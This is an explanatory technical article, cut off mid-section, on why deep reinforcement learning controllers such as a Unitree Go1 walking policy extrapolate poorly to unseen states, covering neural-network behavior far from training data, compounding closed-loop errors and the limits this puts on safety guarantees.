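# Poor extrapolation of deep reinforcement learning agents and why it makes their safety hard to guarantee

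## What a learned controller is and what it means to meet an unseen state

Deep reinforcement learning is a way of building a controller for a robot, a vehicle or a game character without writing its rules by hand. Engineers let a neural network act, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) lists results including a robot hand that handled a Rubik's Cube, a humanoid that walked outdoors, and racing drones that beat human world champions.

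The reward only shapes behavior in situations that come up during training. The network still outputs an action in any other situation, but training gives no particular reason to expect that action to be good. Acting outside the range of situations seen in training is called extrapolation, and deep reinforcement learning agents are often bad at it. This makes their safety hard to guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover every situation the robot could get into, including those that never came up in training.

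### A robot that learned to walk

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a walking controller for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints. Fifty times a second in training, the network receives 48 numbers, called the *observation*, and returns 12 target positions for the joints, called the *action*. Twelve of the numbers in the observation give the body's linear velocity, its rotation, the direction of gravity and the velocity the user has asked for. The other 36 give the position and speed of each joint and the previous action.

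The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. It includes things missing from the 48 numbers in the observation, such as how slippery the floor is and whether there is a step just ahead. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, note that roboticists often write "state" when they mean observation. The difference matters for safety because a controller that works from the current observation alone treats two states that produce the same observation identically, even if they call for different moves.

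The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is the *policy*, and here the neural network is the policy. The *reward* is a weighted sum of 19 terms. Five of them pay for things like matching the commanded velocity and lifting the feet, and fourteen penalize things like slipping or jerky motion. A joint that passes its position limit incurs a weight of −100, against +5 for tracking the commanded speed. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose that large penalty because earlier versions of the policy had driven joints to their limits for single time steps. Training tries to maximize the discounted sum of future rewards,

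$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its weight, and one ten seconds away keeps less than 1%.

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, uses the recorded experience to estimate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the expected reward, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that should increase it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this procedure as stochastic gradient ascent. The Go1 policy was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method for legged robots. Its objective, given in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

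The policy and the robot form a *closed loop*. Each action moves the legs, which changes the state and therefore the next observation. A walking policy that misplaces a foot has to act from a different state, probably a worse one, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it gets next. As He and Xu put it, closed-loop errors change future observations and compound over time.

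### Why the practice happens in simulation

This kind of learning needs a lot of experience. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal by simulating 4,096 copies of it at once. Each copy took 24 time steps before each of the 1,500 policy updates, for a total of about 147 million time steps, or 34 days of continuous walking. The training took under twenty minutes on one workstation graphics card. The Go1 policy took about three hours to train, also with 4,096 simulated robots.

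Doing this on hardware would be slow and would break things. Ha and colleagues point out that legged robots fall easily, and that there is no reliable way to return them to a known starting position before each new attempt. They also caution that although the literature calls PPO "model-free" because the algorithm itself needs no equations of physics, in robotics it usually learns inside a simulator built on such equations.

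So the policy inherits whatever the simulator gets wrong. The *sim-to-real gap* is the set of differences between the simulator and the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give a long catalog of them. Simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and simplify contact and friction. They often model sensor noise as a plain bell curve and let motors respond instantly. They rarely include the battery, although a sagging battery lowers the torque a real motor can deliver. Aljalbout and colleagues keep these differences apart from the *performance gap*, which belongs to one particular policy $\pi$:

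$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|,$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward. A crude simulator can still yield a policy that transfers well, if the policy happens to be robust to what the simulator leaves out. It can also go the other way: training may settle on behavior that scores well only because of an error in the simulated physics.

The standard remedy is *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that one policy has to work across a range of conditions. For the Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and scaled the masses of the robot's parts by factors from 0.8 to 1.3. Every 10 to 15 seconds, they also shoved the simulated robot by resetting its velocity to a random value of up to 1 meter per second. They then kicked the real robot three times, harder each time,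 and it stumbled but never fell. This is encouraging, but three kicks are a small sample, and the only record of their force is the speed the robot picked up.

Randomization covers only the variations someone thought to include. He and Xu cite a 2018 experiment on a quadruped in which randomizing the dynamics didn't achieve transfer until the researchers also improved their model of the motors. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had the same trouble until they replaced the simulated motors with a small network fitted to recordings from the real ones. He and Xu say that people still mostly decide empirically how wide the randomization ranges should be.

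### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

"Unseen" can mean several things. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how a trained agent could come to be in them:

- *On-policy* states are those the agent encounters, with more than some small probability, when it follows its own policy from its usual starting point.
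- *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy could reach from the same starting point, but this one does not.
- *Unreachable* states are those that no policy could reach from there, although the environment's rules still define what would happen next in them.

Good performance in on-policy states they call *repetition*, in off-policy states *interpolation*, and in unreachable states *extrapolation*. "Good" has a precise meaning. Write $v_\pi(s)$ for the reward the agent can actually expect from state $s$ onward, $\hat v(s)$ for its own estimate of that figure, and $v^*(s)$ for the best that any policy could expect. Repetition requires

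$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

for small $\delta$ and $\beta$, in *every*, on-policy state. Interpolation and extrapolation apply the same test to every pairing of a state with an action. One bad state is enough to fail.

They illustrate this with a small grid world. The agent always starts on the same square, and each turn it moves right, either straight or diagonally up or down. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal. The squares on its usual route are on-policy, and the ones it could have visited by choosing other moves are off-policy. Since every move goes right, it can never reach the upper left or lower left corner, or a pocket behind a wall. But an agent placed in the upper left corner could still get to the goal.

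Now suppose this agent learns by filling in a table, with separate entries for each square. If it explores enough, it will eventually have correct entries for every square it can reach, and it will pass the tests for repetition and interpolation. Most people would still not say that it generalizes, because its entries for the upper left corner are whatever they were on the first day. Only the extrapolation test catches this. The usual way of testing a policy, by running it in the environment where it trained, checks repetition, which Witty and colleagues call the weakest of these capabilities. (They also tried the harder test on a video game, Amidar, where a minor change to the board could cut a trained agent's score by an order of magnitude.)

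An off-policy state is not necessarily unseen, because an earlier version of the policy may have visited it during training. A robot whose observation is 48 continuous numbers almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so "on-policy" has to refer to a region of similar states.

There is also a second sense of "extrapolation" in circulation, which goes by range and ignores reachability. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) speaks of interpolation when a test condition lies inside the range of the training conditions, and of extrapolation when it lies outside. The two senses can disagree. A robot trained only on slopes of 10 and 20 degrees can never reach a 15-degree slope in training, but 15 degrees lies comfortably between things it has practiced. For physical quantities the range is usually the more useful guide. Rudin and colleagues trained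 ANYmal on slopes of up to 25 degrees, and past 25 degrees the simulated robots could no longer climb. (How much of that was lack of practice and how much was the limit of the robot's legs and grip, the experiment does not separate.)

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) found in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that extra training in reachable states can improve an agent's performance in unreachable ones, even when those reachable states don't matter for the training task.

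### New states, new physics and bad sensor readings

People use "unfamiliar conditions" for at least three different problems, and a method that handles one may do nothing for the others.

The robot may be in a *new state of the same environment*. For example, the physics and sensors are the same as in training, but the robot is lying on its back between two boxes, a position it never practiced. Witty and colleagues study this case by altering the game's state while keeping the agent's view of it accurate. If the rules that determine an action's effects also change, they prefer to call the problem transfer learning.

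With *changed physics*, the same action in the same position has a different result, for example because the robot is carrying a load or standing on ice. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained simulated agents with mass and damping (resistance to motion) at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values. Jeen then tested them at 1.0 times, which requires interpolation, and at 2.0 times, which requires extrapolation.

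With *corrupted sensor input*, the policy receives false readings even when the robot and the floor are both normal. Jeen tests this separately by adding noise to the observations or dropping them at random. The Go1 has an obvious weak point here because it does not measure its linear velocity directly. Instead, it infers the velocity with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a hidden quantity from noisy readings, and an error in the filter would give the policy the wrong speed even during a normal walk.

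Self-driving cars face all three. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* notes that new places change the states, new road surfaces change the physics, and weather and lighting change the observations.

The distinctions between these problems depend partly on how we define the state. Floor friction affects what happens next, so strictly it is part of the state, and we can always describe changed physics as a new state with a different friction value. In a closed loop, one problem can also lead to another. Ice changes the physics, and half a second later the body is at an angle it never took in training. The distinctions are still useful because a proof may cover one problem and not another. A proof that covers every body position at a friction of 0.4 or more does not cover ice, and one that assumes accurate sensors does not cover a faulty filter.

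### The parts of a guarantee

Here is an invented guarantee for the Go1: *starting from a standstill on a level floor, with friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and shoves that change its speed by at most 1 meter per second, the robot's trunk never comes within 10 centimeters of the ground.* Nobody has proved this, but it has the four parts a guarantee needs: a *property* (the trunk stays above 10 centimeters), a *set of states* from which the guarantee holds (standing still on a level floor), a *model of the world* (the equations of motion plus the stated limits on friction and shoves), and a *probability* (one, because of the word "never").

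If any part is missing, the rest means little. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. If the floor turns out to have a friction of 0.2, outside the assumed range, the guarantee no longer applies. It hasn't been refuted, but it also no longer assures the owner that the robot is safe.

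Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. They express the safety property as a function $c$ of the state $x_k$, the action $u_k$ and the random disturbance $w_k$ at time step $k$, where $c \le 0$ means safe. For the trunk, $c$ would be 10 centimeters minus its height.

A *hard constraint* holds at every step without exception:

$$c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k.$$

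A *probabilistic constraint* holds at each step with probability at least $p$:

$$\Pr\big(c(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p.$$

Because $p$ applies to each step, this can be weaker than it sounds. At fifty steps a second, $p = 0.999$ would allow an average of three violations a minute.

An *encouraged* constraint, also called "soft", permits violations but penalizes them. The condition relaxes to $c \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the violation, and the objective penalizes any $\epsilon$ above zero. A looser variant, used in constrained reinforcement learning, limits only the expected total of $c$ over a whole run. The Go1's penalty of −100 for passing a joint limit is an encouraged constraint. It discourages violations during training but doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit at any particular step afterward.

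The average reward reported during training shows none of this, and a high average does not mean that a policy is safe. Suppose a policy falls once in every thousand 20-second runs, and a run with a fall earns no reward. The falls lower the average reward by 0.1%, which a slightly better match to the commanded speed could easily offset. In operation, the same policy falls about once every five and a half hours. A more cautious policy that never fell but tracked speed a little less closely could well score lower.

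An average reward cannot rule out a single violation, so it is no evidence that a hard constraint holds. Checking a probabilistic constraint requires counting violations, but the reward combines them with foot clearance, smoothness and the other terms. An encouraged constraint is in the objective because an engineer put it there, and it stays there whether the score is high or low. The average also comes from the simulator and covers only the states the policy visited during training. Two policies with identical averages could behave completely differently when the robot is on its back between two boxes.

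## What neural networks output far from their training data

A neural network returns an output for any input of the right size, even one very unlike its training data. The training examples do not determine the output for such an input.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the sine function and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it to show that training data don't determine a function's values outside their range. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so nobody could tell from a noisy sample which one produced it. At 2π the sine is zero and the polynomial is near 12. Infinitely many other functions fit the same sample and take different values outside it. A network's output outside the training range therefore depends on its architecture and on how gradient descent adjusts its weights, and there are theorems about both.

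### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Many networks are built from *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero:

$$\sigma(t) = \max(0, t).$$

Take some input and note which units are on and which are off. For all inputs that share this on/off pattern, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so its output is

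$$f(x) = W_i x + b_i \quad \text{for } x \in \Omega_i,$$

where $\Omega_i$ is the region with that pattern. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe these regions as polytopes, shapes with flat sides, and a side is where some unit switches on or off. If the input is a single number, the graph of the network is a chain of straight segments joined at kinks.

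A network has finitely many regions, so some must extend to infinity. Hein and colleagues show that if you start at the all-zeros input and keep moving in one direction, you eventually enter a region that you never leave. From there, the output changes at a constant rate.

Training data helps by putting the kinks in useful places. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3 using small ReLU networks with at most twelve kinks. With 5 training points the network used ten kinks, and with 150 it used all twelve. The error fell by a factor of about eight, mostly because the kinks were better placed. Beyond −3 and 3 there is no data to show where the curve bends.

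The argument from finitely many regions leaves open how far out the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answered this for a simple kind of network. Choose a direction $v$ and consider the point $tv$, at distance $t$ from the origin in that direction. They proved that as $t$ grows,

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \;\to\; \beta_v \quad \text{for any } h > 0,$$

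where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. The remaining difference shrinks at least in proportion to $1/t$.

The proof assumes a two-layer network (one layer of ReLUs and an output layer), a squared-error loss, and the *neural tangent kernel regime*, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a method that has an exact solution and whose predictions are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples.

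Real networks don't meet these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation every time, and the predictions became linear almost immediately outside that range.

Straight-line extrapolation works if the true function is also linear far from the training data. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Even for linear functions, the training data has to cover every direction from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant, or allowed some inputs to take only one sign, the errors were much larger. A robot's training data can easily violate this condition. For example,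 a robot that has only practiced walking forward has never received a negative velocity command.

### Other activation functions

Replacing the ReLU changes how a network fails far from its training data. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) compares three small networks, one each with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units (the last two level off for large inputs). The networks were fitted to two years of data on how far a soil layer settles under load, and all three matched that data to within about 3 millimeters. None extrapolated correctly to ten years. The ReLU network's predictions kept growing linearly, and the other two networks' predictions flattened too early.

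A plateau at least limits the error, though the output may level off at an unexpected value. A sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to $x^2$ up to a value of 9 leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

They also tested GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth, and is standard in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A single GELU unit grows linearly in one direction and goes to zero in the other, but 14 of the 15 GELU networks they trained at different widths kept growing in both directions. The exception had ended up with only positive input weights. In a network of 64 units fitted to $x^2$ between −3 and 3, 34 units had positive input weights and grew to the right, while the other 30 grew to the left. At 200 and −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, it followed the parabola better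 than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

Another option is to add *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps an infinitely wide network's expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Their motivating example is a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and is given images with brighter pixels than any in its training data. A bound on the voltage would help there if it were low enough for the arm, but the voltage could still be wrong.

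The bound also depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalization can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. Gradient descent doesn't reach those weights in the idealized case.

Unbounded growth is especially harmful in reinforcement learning methods that choose actions with a *Q-function*, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action. If the estimate slopes upward at the edge of the data, the action with the highest estimate lies as far outside the data as the agent can go. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the recorded actions had an average size of 0.6 to 0.8, but a policy trained to maximize the Q-function almost always chose actions at the limit of the allowed range. Adding layer normalization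 bounds the estimate but didn't stop this, because the estimate can still rise all the way to that limit.

### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something quite different in larger networks that process images and text. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions drifted toward one fixed value. It was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best answer for someone who knows the training labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ but can't see the input:

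$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss the network was trained on. With squared error this is the average label. For a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

The experiments covered eight datasets and three loss functions, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. Some shifts were artificial, such as blurred photographs, and others were natural, such as sketches in place of photos or skin images from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier couldn't tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. They found that the higher the score, the smaller the average distance between the network's predictions and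 the optimal constant.

They argue that this happens because the layers of a trained network respond strongly only to the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

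Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Images that an algorithm had altered to fool a classifier produced stronger signals in the network than normal images did, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the constant when the pictures were blurred but not when they were speckled with noise. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. The researchers say they cannot yet fully predict when reversion will occur.

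Rocha and colleagues expect a network's output to keep growing in a straight line when it can be any number and the network has no normalization, particularly if there are few inputs. They expect the output to revert to a constant when the network has high-dimensional inputs, normalization layers, or outputs that must form a probability distribution. Normalization can't be essential to reversion, though, because Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinking signals in networks without it.

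The results probably differ partly because the experiments moved away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the input larger, and a ReLU network passes much of that increase on to its output. Kang and colleagues used images with unfamiliar content or texture, but whose pixel values stayed within the normal range. The walking policy for the Go1 robot could face either problem. One of its 48 inputs might be a joint speed well above anything in training, or all 48 might be individually normal but in a combination that never came up. Neither set of experiments establishes what that policy would do.

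### High confidence is a separate problem

A classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. People often read the largest probability as the network's confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof requires only that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region of the input space, which is very likely to hold for a normally trained network.

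The proof relies on the fact that, far enough from the training data, each class's score changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the top two grows without limit. If the gap grows by only 0.1 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 100 units. With two classes, distance alone has then produced a confidence of 99.995%.

Overconfidence is a separate problem from error because it makes errors harder to detect. A robot could slow down or call for help when its classifier reports 40% confidence, but a wrong answer given with 99.995% confidence looks like any routine decision. An out-of-distribution detector that examines only the classifier's output will miss such inputs. A network that outputs a single number, such as a braking distance, may not report any confidence at all.

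Neural networks aren't always overconfident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, an older design based on the distance to stored examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from the data. Their theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the data. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, image classifiers generally became less confident as the images became less like the training data.

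### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car decelerates at 5 m/s² when it brakes. From a speed of $v$ meters per second it needs $v^2/10$ meters to stop. An engineer trains a ReLU network to predict this distance from the speed, using speeds between 0 and 10 m/s, and the fit is excellent. Suppose also that the last straight piece of the network passes through the correct values at 8 m/s (6.4 meters) and 10 m/s (10 meters). Its slope is 1.8, so beyond 10 m/s the network predicts

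$$\hat d(v) = 10 + 1.8\,(v - 10).$$

The car now drives at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, toward a stationary truck. It needs 40 meters, but the network predicts 28, so the car starts braking 28 meters away. Its speed at the truck is

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 28} = \sqrt{120} \approx 11 \text{ m/s}.$$

It hits the truck at about 39 km/h, without ever having slowed to a speed at which the network's predictions are accurate.

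Now suppose the network reverts to its average output instead. This is more plausible if it works from camera images than if it receives the speed directly. For training speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, the average stopping distance is 3.3 meters. The car therefore starts braking 3.3 meters from the truck and hits it at about 19 m/s, only slightly below its original speed.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | Straight-line prediction (m) | Impact speed, straight line (m/s) | Impact speed, constant 3.3 m (m/s) |
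|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 19 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 28 | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 90 | 46 | 21.0 | 29.4 |

Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant "maximally cautious", but they mean this in a statistical sense. The average stopping distance, for example, would be dangerously short for a fast car. They suggest designing the task so that the optimal constant is also the cautious action. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming each of ten kinds of object in a picture, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the training data, naming any particular object earns −3.5, so a network whose predictions revert to these averages will abstain. The networks did abstain more often as the pictures became less familiar. An ordinary classifier, whose training gave it no incentive to abstain,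 almost never did.

A simpler fix for the braking network is to give it $v^2$ instead of $v$. Stopping distance is then a linear function of the input, which a ReLU network has a good chance of extrapolating correctly. This works because the engineer already knows the physics of braking, but nobody knows which inputs would make the right action a linear function for a robot that stumbles over rubble.

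### How errors compound in a closed loop

The braking network makes one bad prediction. When an agent's actions affect its next inputs, a small error also moves the agent to a less familiar state, where the next error is likely to be larger.

The standard analysis of this effect comes from *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

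$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

At each of the $T$ steps there is at most about an $\epsilon$ chance of a first mistake. After it, the learner may be in a state the expert never visited, where $\epsilon$ does not limit its error rate. In the worst case it then incurs the maximum cost of 1 at each remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. For a 20-second run at 50 steps a second, $T$ is 1,000, and with one mistake in 10,000 decisions the bound allows an extra cost of 100. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1.

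The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, that an action either matches the expert's or doesn't, and that $\epsilon$ is measured only in states the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth, and show how to avoid it. If the learner makes mistakes at rate $\epsilon$ in the states *it* visits, and a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterward, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. Their algorithm, DAgger, repeatedly runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far.

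*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the performance gap between an expert and a learner that simply copies it can be limited to linear growth with task length. This holds if training uses a logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, and the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same policy at every step. On a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the learners did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks, after total reward was rescaled to be comparable across task lengths.

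A robot's joint target is a continuous number, so a learner will practically never match it exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is 117 times as large after fifty steps, which is one second of walking.

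Their worst-case result applies to smooth, deterministic learners that never interact with the expert or the environment after the demonstrations. The demonstrations are consistent with two systems, either of which the learner could be controlling, and a correction that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. Copying works much better if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. In their simulations, committing to several actions at a time instead of choosing a new one at every step also helped.

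An agent that learns from reward by trial and error has an advantage here, because it practices in the states its own mistakes lead to. The random shoves in the Go1's training give the policy practice at recovering from more such states. But that practice covers only the disturbances in the simulator, and policy-gradient training uses only experience from states the policy visited.

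## Why training by reward leaves unvisited states undetermined

If the policy never visits a state during training, a bad action there doesn't lower its reward, so training doesn't correct it. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) examines the consequences in a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

### Training from a single starting state

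The problem is the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard one in control theory. The state $x_h$ at step $h$ is a list of $D$ numbers, and the controller has to bring them all to zero. The state changes according to

$$x_{h+1} = A x_h + B u_h,$$

where $u_h$ is the action, the matrix $A$ describes what the system does on its own, and $B$ describes the effect of the action. The policy is a matrix $K$ that sets $u_h = K x_h$. The cost of a run, which is a reward with the sign reversed, adds up the squared distance from zero over a horizon of $H$ steps:

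$$J(K) = \sum_{h=0}^{H} \|x_h\|^2.$$

Actions carry no penalty and can push the state in any direction, so an ideal controller brings the state to zero in one step. Training starts with $K = 0$, a controller that does nothing, and lowers the cost by gradient descent.

Suppose the state has two dimensions and every training run starts at $e_1 = (1, 0)$. The first column of $K$ is the action at $e_1$, and the second column is the action at $e_2 = (0, 1)$. A controller gets the best possible training score if it sends $e_1$ straight to zero, which fixes the first column. The second column can contain any two numbers, so infinitely many controllers get the best possible training score, and they take different actions at $e_2$.

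To see which of these controllers gradient descent finds, let $A$ and $B$ both be the identity matrix, so that the state stays where it is unless the controller moves it. A run from $e_1$ then never leaves the first axis. Each gradient step changes $K$ only along directions the runs have visited, so the second column stays at zero however long training from $e_1$ continues. The trained controller is optimal from $e_1$ but does nothing at $e_2$. A run from $e_2$ has a cost of 1 at each of the $H+1$ time points, while the ideal controller's total cost is 1, so the excess cost is $H$. From $(1, 1)$, the controller immediately sets the first coordinate to zero but leaves the second at 1 for the rest of the run.

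Razin and colleagues prove more generally that in any such linear system, the trained controller outputs zero in every state at right angles to all the states it visited during training. It does so because $K$ started at zero and training left that part of it unchanged, not because the controller learned to be cautious. If $K$ had started with other values there, it would have kept them.

### Systems that explore by themselves

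Suppose instead that $A$ swaps the two coordinates at every step, while $B$ is still the identity. The untrained controller still does nothing, but a run that starts at $e_1$ now alternates between $e_1$ and $e_2$. The first gradient step therefore uses data from both states.

The correct action is $-e_2$ at $e_1$ and $-e_1$ at $e_2$. For an even horizon and a suitable learning rate, one gradient step gives

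$$K e_1 = -e_2, \qquad K e_2 = -\frac{H}{H+2}\, e_1.$$

The action at $e_1$ is exactly right, and the action at $e_2$ has the right direction but is slightly too small. The run first reaches $e_2$ one step later than $e_1$, so its visits to $e_2$ have fewer later costs to influence. The squared error at $e_2$, relative to a controller that does nothing there, is at most

$$\frac{4}{(H+2)^2},$$

which is 0.25 for $H = 2$ and 0.028 for $H = 10$. Training then stops. The controller now sends $e_1$ to zero in one step, so no training run ever reaches $e_2$ again, and the remaining error stays.

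This result also differs from supervised learning, where gradient descent picks the linear predictor with the smallest weights when many fit the data equally well. In the regulator problem, the smallest-weight controller with a perfect training score does nothing at $e_2$, but policy gradient finds a different controller.

Most systems fall between staying still and visiting every direction in turn. With a randomly drawn $A$, a run drifts away from its starting direction by itself. Razin and colleagues prove that a single gradient step then improves the controller's expected behavior in starting states at right angles to the training start. The theorem requires an extremely small learning rate, so the improvement it guarantees is tiny, at most about 1.5 parts in 100 billion with five dimensions and a horizon of five. In experiments of that size, extrapolation was far better than this guarantee,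 substantial though imperfect, after training on random systems and five-dimensional versions of the swap, whereas training on systems that stay still led to none.

The researchers also trained ReLU networks to hold a simulated pendulum upright and to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target. An untrained network outputs almost nothing, so both machines fall through lower positions early in training. The trained networks could then recover almost perfectly from new starting positions below the training ones. The quadcopter could also handle some starts off to the side, though its results varied with their distance from the training starts.

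A good training score did not guarantee this outcome. The researchers added a term to the objective that encouraged the wrong destination from new starts, and the resulting networks did well from the training starts and badly elsewhere. The main tests were also fairly easy, because the new starts lay where a falling machine would pass anyway. No theorem applies to these networks, and the theory for linear controllers assumes exact gradients computed from known equations, whereas PPO estimates its gradients from samples.

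Two changes can remove the ambiguity in the linear problem. One is to train from starts that cover every direction, which in the example means adding $e_2$. The other is to penalize actions. Suppose the swapping system runs forever and the reward penalizes a unit of action as much as a unit of distance. The best controller then removes about 62% of the state at each step, so a run from $e_1$ goes to $0.38\,e_2$, then to $0.15\,e_1$, and keeps alternating between the axes. Only a controller that acts correctly on both axes gets the best score. The penalty doesn't remove the ambiguity in the system that stays still, because its runs never leave the first axis.

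### Values of actions that are not in the data

A policy-gradient agent collects new experience as it changes. In *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log instead, for example because trial and error on the real machine would be dangerous. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup showed in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) that standard algorithms can fail badly at this, even with a million recorded steps.

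The algorithms they studied learn a Q-function, the estimate of an action's total future reward. For a recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, they move the estimate toward the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

The last term is the estimated value of the action the *current* policy would take next. If the log contains no similar action in a similar state, this estimate is an extrapolation. Suppose the true value is 10 and the network returns 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the recorded action is then 39.6 too high, even though that action is in the data. The error then spreads backward to earlier steps.

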